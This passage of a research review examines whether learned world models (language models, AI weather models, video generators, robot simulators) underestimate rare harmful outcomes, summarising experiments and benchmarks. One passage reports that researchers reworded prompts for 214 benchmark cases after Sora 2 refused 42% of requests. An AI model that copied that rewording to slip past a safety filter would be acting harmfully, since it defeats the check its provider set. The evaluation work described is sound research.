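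The approach addresses the right weaknesses, but it is a research proposal with worked scenarios and no experiments. Its extra terms also have to be trained on examples, and the risk term cannot learn about wiped disks from 5,000 clean runs. Ma and colleagues suggest getting some of the missing labels from simulation or deliberate interventions, but a hazard can be simulated only if someone has thought of it.

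Showing the model rare events more often is simpler, but the predicted probabilities then need recalibration, as Ma and colleagues briefly mention. If engineers repeat each example of a wiped disk 100 times, a true chance of 1 in 10,000 appears in the training data as about 1%, and a well-fitted model will predict about that. Dividing the predicted odds by 100 restores the right value. This correction is much harder when engineers don't know the factor, as when they have mixed accident footage from several sources and nobody recorded the original frequencies.

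Theory can't tell us how large these effects are in real models. They depend on how quickly a network loses early signs, how large a reward gap raters create between a crash and a clean drive, and how much a planner's candidates share the same blind spot. These factors vary between systems, and each can change the result by orders of magnitude. The most important unknown is generalisation. A model trained on thousands of accounts of deleted files may give a sensible probability to a failure that its own records never contained, or it may follow those clean records and predict success. Theory can't settle which will happen, so researchers have to train models on data whose true frequencies they know and measure what they predict.

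## Training experiments: removing extremes and adding preference training

### Languages with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check directly whether a language model estimates it correctly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by inventing a language. They trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the text it generated as a language for other models to learn. Because the network computes an exact probability for each sentence, they knew the true values. New models, most of them also GPT-2 networks, learned from a million generated sentences. LeBrun and colleagues then tested them on 500,000 fresh ones and measured

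error = ln *p*(model) − ln *p*(true)

An error of −2.3 means that the model's probability is ten times too low.

The models underestimated most of the test sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of this error over sentences drawn from the language is the negative of the KL divergence, so it is below zero for every imperfect model. The models also underestimated rarer sentences more. Length may explain part of this, since long sentences are usually improbable and their errors add up over more words.

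The models did much better on the sentences they had trained on. After about five passes through the data, a medium-sized GPT-2 gave almost exactly the right probability to both common and rare training sentences, but it still underestimated new ones. Testing it only on training sentences would have made it look calibrated.

LeBrun and colleagues trained the models on 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. The errors shrank at first, then levelled off for most of the distribution. This counts against the idea that enough data and a flexible enough model will get rare cases right, because the GPT-2 models were of the same type as the network that defined the language. But the models were tiny by present standards, and a plateau at 30 million sentences doesn't show what would happen with billions.

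LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by damaging test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The model overestimated the probability of the heavily damaged sentences, but not of the common ones. A terminal simulator might likewise give too little probability to errors that real machines produce and too much to garbled output that no machine would print. The underestimation was also worse for more predictable languages, which is a concern for terminal simulators because terminal output is usually more predictable than prose.

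A rare sentence doesn't necessarily describe a rare event, though. "So what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million in the invented language, although it describes nothing unusual. A prediction can describe a wiped disk in thousands of ways, and the probability of the event is the sum of their probabilities. A model that underestimates every wording also underestimates the event, but if some of the missing probability has gone to clumsy descriptions of the same event, the total may be about right. The experiment therefore suggests which way a model is likely to err on rare consequences, but not by how much.

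### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

LeBrun and colleagues' models were trained on many kinds of rare sentences. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead removed a whole class of extremes from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the weather records don't contain it.

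The full training set covered 1979 to 2015. The researchers made one copy without any samples in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control copy that lost just as many samples but kept the strong storms. They trained five models on each copy and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

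One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The models trained on strong storms predicted this rapid strengthening, though about a day late, and in almost all their forecasts the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first. In their forecasts, the pressure never went below 980 hPa in five days, so they predicted only a moderate Category 3 storm.

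The other storms gave similar results. When the researchers started a forecast from a cyclone already stronger than anything in the reduced training set, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that set. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

FourCastNet is not conditioned on actions, so the experiment can't show how a model handles a counterfactual action. It is also not a probabilistic generator. It gives one forecast for each starting state, and the researchers got a range of forecasts by varying the starting state slightly and using five separately trained models. The experiment therefore tests support, not calibration. It is still relevant to world models because FourCastNet, like them, learns to predict the next state from records. The control copy rules out the smaller amount of data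 as the cause of the failure, which came from the lack of strong tropical cyclones in the training data.

All five models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would stay well short of Category 5, so a penalty based on their disagreement, like the one in the previous section, would have given little warning. These models were also about as accurate as the others on global weather and cyclone paths, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

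### Learning from similar disasters elsewhere

Theory left open whether a model would predict a failure missing from its training data by drawing on related cases. Sun and colleagues found that this depends on how the cases are related. Their reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. This is probably because storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water. Weaker tropical cyclones in the training set did not help enough either.

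Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The researchers also trained models without strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These models predicted that every tested storm in the ocean with the removed data would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as models trained on the full data.

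Newer models have passed a similar test with a real event. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the highest value for that area in the models' training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested where this ability came from by training GraphCast further on altered records. In these records, similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm, while Dubai's records were unchanged. After this training, GraphCast forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

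The researchers conclude that GraphCast learned from heavier storms in other places, which they call translocation, and that it did not extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The altered records taught GraphCast that heavy storms bring at most 30 mm of rain, and even a model able to extrapolate would have learned this false limit. The cyclone experiment is better evidence against extrapolation because it deleted the strong storms without replacing them.

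By analogy, a model with no record of Steam's script wiping a disk might still predict it after training on cases where other scripts wiped disks because a different variable was empty. Thousands of records of small, recoverable deletions would probably help much less. The analogy is limited because the same physics governs cyclones in both oceans, while two programs can respond very differently to an empty variable.

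A model can underpredict extreme rainfall even when its training data includes heavier storms. Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained rainfall of up to 126 mm from such storms, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm.

This is partly because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. The scoring also discourages sharp forecasts. A model that predicts a downpour slightly to one side of where it falls is penalized in both places, so a blurred forecast is safer. FuXi, a third model, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Rarity can't explain this difference, because the event and the training data were the same.

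Dubai may also be a favourable case. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a conventional model built on the equations of the atmosphere still consistently outperformed GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models on record-breaking weather.

### Weather models that generate many futures

Blurring mainly affects models that give a single forecast. A generative model can produce many sharp, different futures, so one might expect it to represent extremes better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 178 tropical cyclones and compared them with an ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of about 50 runs of a physics-based model. The researchers did not remove any storms from training, so they tested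 extremes that were scarce in the data but present.

The generative models predicted a cyclone's path better than its strength. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, a diffusion model, both tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of their forecasts was not well calibrated.

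Around the cyclones of 2021 to 2023, GenCast had average scores 3% to 5% better than FourCastNet 3 on a standard measure of probabilistic forecasts for most of the forecast period. But it underestimated peak winds by more over roughly the first six days, so choosing between the models by average score would have favored the one that predicted weaker storms.

The training records are another source of error. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which all three models trained, understates the strongest cyclone winds. FGN and an operational version of GenCast were trained further on data with stronger winds, but the storms they generated remained closer to those in ERA5. This looks like a lasting effect of the initial training on ERA5, although Chalumeau and colleagues did not run the experiment that would prove it.

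All the test cases were storms that actually formed, so the study measured how well the models predict the path and strength of a known cyclone. It did not test whether they give the right probability to a cyclone forming at all, which is often what a planner needs to know about a rare harm.

Better training records seem to help models forecast storm strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a generative model trained on general atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. It forecast storm strength better than specialised regional models did, even though its input was coarser than that of ordinary global models. Earlier models may therefore have been limited more by a lack of good examples of intense storms than by coarse resolution.

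In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the removal experiment with a generative model. Their diffusion model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates the rest. They withheld 96 stretches of storm data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak.

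This result is compatible with the FourCastNet result because StormGen had more help. The researchers prompted it to produce an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data. They also withheld only storms that were both very long and very intense, so the model could still have learned from storms with one of those extremes. The result shows that a generative model can produce events outside its training data when prompted for them.

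It doesn't show how often such storms occur, and StormGen tends to make them too wet. For Harvey, the median forecast over two watersheds near Houston was 268 mm of rain in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues accept that the storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

Another way to produce an unseen extreme is to search for starting conditions that lead to it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until the simulated storm had a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The search is useful for emergency planning because it finds a possible disaster, but it doesn't estimate how likely that disaster is.

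Two studies of climate emulators, which learn to imitate slower climate models, had more encouraging results on the probabilities of extremes. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) found that its emulator's most extreme values were mostly within 10% of the original model's, with modest underestimates for humidity and wind. In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026), diffusion models covered more of the range of extreme rainfall than a model that gave a single answer, but some reference values still fell outside the range they generated. Developers can train an emulator on as many simulated years as they have the resources to run, but they can't produce more records of real disasters.

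### Language models before and after preference training

The experiments so far changed or examined distribution fitting. Preference training could also change the tail. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training affects language models by comparing base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with RLHF.

Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. After RLHF, the models had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, which included web pages, news and scientific papers. They were also worse at predicting conversations with chat assistants, even though RLHF had trained them for that role. When Li and colleagues trained the models from before and after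 RLHF further on each type of text, the RLHF models still did worse, so the decline was not easy to reverse.

Perplexity is an average and could rise without any particular effect on rare outcomes, so Li and colleagues also looked at how the models spread probability across tokens. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The RLHF models also gave far fewer tokens a probability above 1 in 100 million.

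The narrowing disappeared on text written by people, where the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A world model's rollout consists of its own text, so an evaluator who only scored recorded outcomes could miss a loss of variety that appears when the model generates a future.

The loss was easy to see in complete texts. Li and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each of 80 prompts. With RLHF, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60% of the continuations on average, and the same long phrases often came in the same order. They had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model had a similar variety of short phrases, but the RLHF models still repeated far more of the long ones. If rollouts repeat the same sequence of phrases in this way, 100 of them may cover far fewer than 100 alternatives.

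Typicality bias could contribute to this. It is the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text regardless of its merits. Suppose that this adds *a* ln *q*(*y*) to the reward, where *q*(*y*) is the probability of outcome *y* before preference training. In the optimum derived earlier, with nothing else affecting the reward, the new probabilities become

*π*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + *a*/*β*)

With *a* equal to half of *β*, the exponent is 1.5. A harm with a probability of 1 in 100 falls to about 1 in 1,000, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 1 in a million. A preference for the familiar therefore lowers the smallest probabilities most, whereas a fixed dislike of a harm lowers every small probability by the same factor. A weak preference is enough, since if *β* is 0.1, raters need to choose the usual outcome over the 1 in 10,000 outcome only 61% of the time.

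In this idealised case, engineers could undo the damage by raising each probability to the power 2/3 and rescaling. This would work less well on real models, because their reward has other components and they sample one token at a time. Making each token more random would also produce more nonsense, which is less useful than realistic failures.

Some of the change in Li and colleagues' comparison may come from an earlier stage of training, because developers usually train a chat model on example conversations before they use preferences. The study also measured ordinary text rather than predictions of harm. If raters value warnings, preference training might make a model mention dangers more often even as its wording becomes more uniform. It is therefore an inference that lost diversity leads to missed catastrophes. A direct test would give one model the same risky actions before and after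 preference training and count the harms in its rollouts. If the true chance of harm is 1%, 1,000 rollouts from a calibrated model should contain about ten harms, while a model that underestimates the chance tenfold would produce about one.

Li and colleagues suspect that the conflict is fundamental. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to make its own next steps predictable, whereas a world model has to preserve the real uncertainty about what happens next. They suggest that general systems might combine separate models for acting and predicting. For example, a developer could use the RLHF model as the agent and the base model as its simulator. The simulator would avoid distortion from preference training but would still have the gaps in its original training data.

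## Video generators tested against known odds and documented accidents

Checking a model's probabilities by counting the harms in its rollouts requires knowing the true probabilities, which are unknown for most actions. Some researchers therefore test video generators on coins, dice and similar devices, which have known odds but no harmful outcomes. Others use documented accidents, even though the odds of the harm are unknown.

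### Coins, spinners and falling pencils

*PAWBENCH* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven video generators on 50 small scenes. Each scene is a picture and an instruction for a single action, such as flicking a coin once. Every generator made 50 videos of each scene from the same picture and instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, then recorded how each video ended.

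In 25 of the scenes, the true probabilities follow from symmetry or counting, as with a fair coin or a spinner with equal sectors. For these, Pu and colleagues measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's frequencies and the true probabilities. If a generator's coin lands heads in 70% of its videos, its distance from a fair coin is

½ (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2

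or 20 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The distance is the share of probability that the model has put in the wrong place.

The other 25 scenes have possible outcomes that can be listed but whose odds are unknown, such as a bowling ball rolled at seven pins or a dog reaching for a toy under a bar. These scenes are scored by coverage, the share of the listed outcomes that appear at least once in the 50 videos. Unlike the distance, coverage does not test whether the outcomes appear with the right probabilities.

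No generator did well on both distance and coverage. The average distance ranged from 20.5 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super to 43.1 for HappyHorse, an Alibaba model. The mean over all eleven was 31.2, about as far off as a coin that lands heads 81% of the time. Small samples can't explain distances this large, because samples of the same size from the true distributions would average about 8.3. Coverage ranged from 41.8% for Veo 3.1 Fast, a Google model, to 71.7% for LTX-2.3.

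These averages leave out scenes in which fewer than 20 of the 50 videos had a readable ending. Depending on the generator, 24% to 100% of the scenes with known odds passed this check, as did 72% to 100% of the others. LTX-2.3 had the lowest pass rate in both groups, so its leading coverage score is based on 18 of 25 scenes. The automatic reading of endings matched a human panel's on 722 (81%) of the 888 videos where both gave a clear answer. Even if every misreading favoured the same side, errors at that rate would make a fair coin look like 69/31 at most.

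Pu and colleagues also checked whether the odds change when the physical setup does. An upright pencil should fall left or right equally often, while one that leans left should always fall left. Wan2.2, an open model from Alibaba, made the upright pencil fall left in 16 videos and right in 33. The leaning pencil fell left in 27 and right in 19. The lean made falls to the left more common, as it should, but the pencil still fell against its lean in 41% of the readable videos. Irrelevant changes often affected the odds too. When the researchers added a sign suggesting an outcome to a board where a ball drops through pegs, the odds shifted a lot in several models, although the sign could not affect the ball. This matters for safety because danger often depends on one physical detail, such as whether the food going into a pan of hot oil is frozen.

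*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme failures in a similar test of six generators on nine scenes, with 32 videos for each combination. All 32 of Veo 3.1's dice landed on the same number. Chance was an implausible explanation for the errors in 28 of the 44 combinations with enough usable videos. The paper warns that such models "mask critical tail risks" when engineers use them to test vehicles and robots. The concern is reasonable, because a model that misses five faces of a die in 32 videos, when each face has a true chance of 1 in 6, gives little reason to trust it on an outcome with a chance of 1 in 10,000. But it is an extrapolation, because the test contains almost no tail outcomes.

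The closest thing to a rare outcome is the green pocket on a roulette wheel, which has a 1 in 37 chance. A perfect model would produce no green in 32 spins about 42% of the time, so a model that never produces green could easily pass a test of that length.

A model that makes a rare outcome too common is easier to detect than one that makes it too rare. A ball that falls through ten rows of pegs should reach the leftmost slot about once in 1,000 drops and the next slot about once in 100. On an animated version of the board, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 sent far too many balls to these two slots. So when a model's videos concentrate on a few outcomes, those outcomes aren't always the most likely ones.

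PAWBench has the same limit. Its outcomes are mostly ordinary, and 50 videos without a harm are compatible with a model probability of up to 5.8%. Its distance measure doesn't reveal rare omissions either. A generator that left out an outcome with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 but was otherwise perfect would score 0.01, far below the 8.3 that chance alone produces. PAWBench also excludes unexpected endings before scoring. If a ball comes to rest outside the listed slots, it treats the video as unreadable, however clear the ending is. That is sensible for measuring the odds of a board game, but real accidents are often outcomes that nobody listed in advance.

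### Attempts to correct the odds

Pu and colleagues then tried to improve the odds by changing the prompts, the starting noise and the training data.

In one version of the prompt experiment, the language model GPT-5.5 looked at each scene, chose a possible outcome and wrote a prompt asking for it. This increased the average distance from the true odds for all four generators. GPT-5.5's own choices were 44.3 away from those odds, further than any of the generators had been without help. When the researchers instead requested outcomes in the correct proportions, the distances fell to between 10.8 and 18. But this method requires knowing the odds already, so it can't be used to find the probability of an accident. The generators also produced the requested outcome in only 38% to 58% of the videos.

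In the noise experiment, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and drew the starting noise in groups of five samples chosen to differ from one another. Coverage rose by 3 to 9 percentage points for the three generators they tested. This helps someone who can run only a few dozen rollouts see more of what the model can produce. It doesn't make a harmful outcome more probable in the model, because the odds for each video stay the same.

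Classifier-free guidance, a related setting, controls how strongly the prompt shapes the video. Sadeghi and colleagues lowered it on the only model where they could change it, and the outcomes became more varied, but more of the videos were unusable. Developers who tune this setting for clean videos may therefore be reducing the variety of outcomes.

Changing the training data had the clearest effect on the model itself. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.2 on five sets of 2,000 pencil videos that differed only in how many of the pencils fell left, then counted how often the pencil fell left in the readable videos each version generated.

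| Training videos that fall left | Upright pencil falls left | Left-leaning pencil falls left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 50% | 100% |

None of the five versions gets both pencils right. The frequencies in the training data affect the predictions, but not one for one. When 80% of the pencils in the training videos fell left and 20% fell right, only 1 of 49 readable generated videos of the upright pencil showed a fall to the right. The model doesn't always underrepresent the less common outcome, however. In the second row of the table, falls to the left made up 20% of the training videos and 32% of the generated ones.

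The model mostly learned a bias toward one direction, which it applied to both pencils. Adding accident videos to a training set could similarly make a model predict more accidents after safe actions as well as dangerous ones. This experiment used only pencils, so testing that possibility would require an experiment with actual accidents.

### From an accident source to a scored video

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators show the harm that can follow a dangerous action. One case comes from a US Consumer Product Safety Commission experiment in which frozen battered shrimp with frost on the surface goes into an uncovered pot of oil at about 175 °C. The frost turns to steam almost instantly and throws hot oil out of the pot, which can burn people or start a fire.

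The researchers reduced each source to a short record of the harm, its trigger, how to prevent it and where the information came from. The language model GPT-5.1 then turned such records into scenes for a robot. Each scene description lists the objects, their condition (frozen shrimp, for example), their positions, the robot's actions and the expected harm. An image generator drew the moment before the accident, and people checked that details such as frost were visible and that the layout made sense. They rejected about 35% of the household images.

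The video generator received the approved picture and an instruction that described the actions and important conditions, such as the food being frozen, but didn't mention splashing oil or fire. The generator made eight videos, and three people scored each one without knowing which system had made it.

Each video earned one point if it preserved the dangerous starting conditions and one if the robot carried out the risky action. It also earned 0, 0.4, 0.7 or 1 for the outcome, depending on how well the type and severity of the harm matched the source. The outcome counted only if the other two were right, so a fire that broke out while the robot was still holding the shrimp earned no outcome points. In several systems' videos, the frozen food went into the oil and cooked normally, which earned full marks for the scene and the action but zero for the outcome.

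The full benchmark has 909 cases in homes, laboratories and factories. Lai and colleagues ran six systems on it and kept the best of the eight videos for each case. They counted a case as a strict success if its best video had the right scene, the right action and an average outcome score of at least 0.8.

| System | Length of video | Strict success, all 909 cases | Success where scene and action were right |
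|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 8 seconds | 13.3% | 121 of 515 (23.5%) |
| Sora 2 | 8 seconds | 7.37% | 67 of 387 (17.3%) |
| Wan2.5 | 5 seconds | 0% | 0 of 330 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 5 seconds | 0% | 0 of 283 |
| WoW | About 5 seconds | 0% | 0 of 242 |
| HunyuanVideo | About 5 seconds | 0% | 0 of 229 |

The last column is more useful here because a system that never shows the shrimp dropping into the oil has not predicted what happens next. Scores based on the best of eight videos also overstate how well the systems usually do. Across all videos with the right scene and action, Veo 3.1 succeeded in 14.7% and OpenAI's Sora 2 in 9.8%.

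### Whether a low score means an underestimate

Lai and colleagues point out that an action that led to a documented accident need not do so every time, so these numbers don't prove that video generators underestimate harm. If frosted shrimp made the oil erupt in 15% of real attempts, a perfect model would show an eruption in about 15% of its videos. Veo 3.1's overall rate of 14.7% would be nearly ideal for such a case.

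This objection is stronger because 308 of the benchmark's 350 source records come from safety guidance and only 42 from incident reports. Safety rules often forbid actions that are usually harmless, because the rare bad outcome is severe enough to justify the rule. A video in which somebody breaks such a rule and no harm follows may be the most realistic prediction. The scores for Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 therefore don't show whether the predicted risk of harm is too low, or by how much.

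SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and WoW had the right scene and action in 754 of their selected videos, but none of these earned even partial credit for showing the expected harm. The unselected videos did no better, since the researchers would have selected a video with partial credit over one without. If the expected harm truly followed in just 5% of these cases, a calibrated model would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing no harm in all 229 of HunyuanVideo's videos. Many cases share a source and aren't independent, so the exact figure means little. Still, a calibrated model could plausibly show no harm in this many videos only if the true risk averaged around 1% or less.

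It is surely higher than that in some of them. The source records include sodium metal dropped into water, which reacts violently. The zeros are therefore good evidence that these systems underestimate harm on average, but much weaker evidence about any single case, because each case has only eight videos.

A model might also predict a different accident from the one in the source. Two new annotators rewatched all 1,385 selected videos that had the right scene and action but scored zero for the outcome. They found another plausible hazard in 117 (8.5%) and a harmless continuation in the rest. For the three systems with no partial credit, they found one in 24 of 754 videos (about 3%).

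Badly written cases don't explain the result either. Three certified safety specialists checked 300 cases against their sources. At least two of them approved the inputs, physics and severity in 251 cases, and removing the other 49 barely changed the scores. The specialists judged whether the harm was physically justified, not how often it would happen, so the missing frequencies can't be obtained from their audit.

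Video length is a more serious problem. The only two systems that ever succeeded were also the only two that made eight-second videos. According to the sources, the harm begins within three seconds of the trigger in 94% of cases, which should fit into a five-second video. But if the robot takes three and a half seconds to tip the shrimp into the pot, only one and a half remain. Lai and colleagues didn't measure how much time was left after the trigger, so some of the zeros may come from videos that ended before the accident could happen. The test doesn't cover harms that take minutes or days.

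The Sora 2 service refused 42% of the requests, and the researchers reworded the prompts for 214 cases to get their eight videos. Counting refusals of the original prompts as failures lowers Sora 2's success rate where scene and action were right from 17.3% to 16%. The change is small, but a refusal is a different kind of failure from a harmless video. An engineer can program a planner to stop when it gets no prediction, whereas a video of shrimp cooking without incident supports going ahead.

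Because the true frequencies are missing, comparing two versions of the same case is more informative than a single score. The researchers wrote safe counterparts for 72 risky cases, changing only the condition that causes the harm. In one pair, the food is frozen in the first version and thawed and dried in the second. Among the pairs where both versions had the right scene and action, the results were:

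| System | Harm in the risky version | Harm in the safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 16 of 68 | 2 of 68 |
| Sora 2 | 9 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wan2.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| WoW | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 clearly respond to whether the food is frozen. A planner with enough rollouts from either model could learn to thaw the food first, even if the model's probabilities were too low in both versions. The other four systems' videos would give the planner no reason to do so. Veo 3.1's dice all landed on the same number, so a model can get the odds wrong in a game of chance and still respond to a condition that makes an accident more likely. A model could also score well on coins and spinners but fail to predict accidents.

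### Rare scenes on request

Developers describe their models' handling of rare events much more favourably. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, wrote that its world model "can simulate exceedingly rare events", such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo argues that this training lets the company explore situations its own cars have never recorded. Its model generates both camera images and 3D laser-scanner measurements, and the examples include a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and a car driving out of a fire.

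Engineers produce rare driving scenes by describing them in words, placing other road users in the layout or choosing how the simulated car drives. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents a horse in city traffic and a snow-covered road at night as examples of rare scenes that its model can generate.

This is an advantage for testing a car. An engineer who wants to know whether the car brakes for an elephant needs a realistic elephant, and it doesn't matter that the model would hardly ever produce one unprompted. Engineers can estimate how often rare events happen from real driving instead. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so an event that happens once in 10 million miles should have occurred about 20 times. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the simulated worlds are also used to train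 the driving system on unusual situations. For training, someone has to decide how often each situation appears, because a car that meets an elephant on every tenth simulated drive may learn to brake unnecessarily, for example at shadows.

Evidence from Lai and colleagues supports the developers on one point. For 200 cases, they added the documented harm to the instruction, so that the prompt said, for example, what the shrimp would do to the oil. The systems then showed the harm in 84% to 94.5% of cases, including 84% to 86% for the three that had never shown it when given only the actions. With only the actions, strict success on the same 200 cases was between zero and 13.5%. The first measure is less demanding because it requires only that the harm appears, and the services also refused more of the explicit requests, about 21% overall. But the difference is far too large for these factors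 to explain fully, so the systems can depict harms such as burning oil but usually leave them out when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Depicting a harm and predicting it are different tasks. A world model used for prediction has to supply

*p*(harm | scene, action)

When the prompt names the harm, the model instead generates a video from

*p*(video | scene, action, harm)

The second distribution is conditioned on the harm, so its quality can't be used to judge the first. A planner uses the model to predict whether an action will lead to a fire, so it can't specify the fire in the input.

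Lai and colleagues can't tell why the systems omit the harm. The models may fail to predict what frost does in hot oil, or their training may have steered them away from showing accidents, as preference training can in theory. Running a model locally removes an online service's filters but not the effects of training. A model steered away from accidents may need different fine-tuning, while one that hasn't learned that frost makes hot oil splash needs better examples.

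Even when a prompt states the outcome, generators depict it less reliably than the developers' examples suggest. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, tested image and video generators on 80 everyday tasks, each with its usual tool, two unusual tools that would work (such as a coin for turning a screw) and two that would not (such as a sponge for cutting a carrot). One version of the prompts required the models to infer the result, and the other stated it.

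When the prompt didn't state the result, an automatic judge scored the accuracy of Sora 2's tool interactions at 63% for ordinary tools, 40% for unusual ones and 36% for unsuitable ones. Stating the result changed these scores by no more than two points. Sora 2 did much better in the accident study, where it depicted 93% of harms on request, probably because the two tests demand different things. Flames and splashes are common in videos and easy to add to a kitchen scene, while a coin used as a screwdriver has to fit into the screw's slot and turn it. The failures with unsuitable tools are particularly relevant to planning, because models tended to show the familiar result anyway, such as a walnut cracking when the tool was too soft to break it.

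Engineers can also find rare events without describing them in the prompt, by searching through the random noise from which a video starts. *StressDream* (2026) adjusts this noise over 20 steps, using a second model to measure how closely the video matches a target such as a collision. On five examples of rare driving events, the result matched the target better than the best of 40 random videos. This shows that the generator can produce such events, and that 40 random videos may not be enough to find a close match. Like the search for a stronger Hurricane Fiona, this method doesn't estimate how likely the event is.

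One of Waymo's uses does require the model to predict an outcome that nobody has specified. Waymo says engineers can replay a recorded drive with a different action, to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. If a simulated cyclist always brakes in time, giving way looks unnecessary, and an engineer may make the car less cautious at every similar junction. Waymo's examples show that the model keeps such a scene realistic when the car takes a new route. They include no count of how often the new route ends in a crash, and no comparison with what happens on real roads when drivers go ahead instead of giving way.

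## Robot world models that predict success for failing actions

A world model's predictions about a robot arm are easy to check. If the arm drops a cup, someone can put the cup back and run different commands from the same position. Waymo's engineers can replay a drive with a different action, but they can't repeat the real left turn to see whether the prediction was right.

Researchers have built tests for whether robot world models predict success for failing actions. They take a situation in which a sequence of actions succeeds, change the actions so that they fail, and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. If the predictions look the same, the model is ignoring the change. Testing only the failing version would not be enough, because a model that always predicts failure would get a perfect score.

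Robot world models are likely to predict success for some actions that would fail, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. As the theory section explained, a model that has seen only one action in a situation can fit its data without learning what other actions would do.

### Six ways to fumble an object

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested twelve model configurations on tasks such as picking up fruit, pouring and folding cloth. Six of them take raw motor commands and six take a written instruction. The researchers altered commands that normally succeed in one of six ways:

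- halving the strength of the grip
- opening the hand while the robot carries the object
- shifting the hand's movements earlier, so that it opens before the arm arrives
- shaking the arms during contact
- bending the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees
- extending the reach by 30%, so that the hand overshoots

Optimism bias here means the share of failing actions for which the world model shows success. To measure it, a vision-language model compares seven late frames from the original and altered predictions. If the object appears to be in the same place or state in most of them, the altered prediction counts as optimistic.

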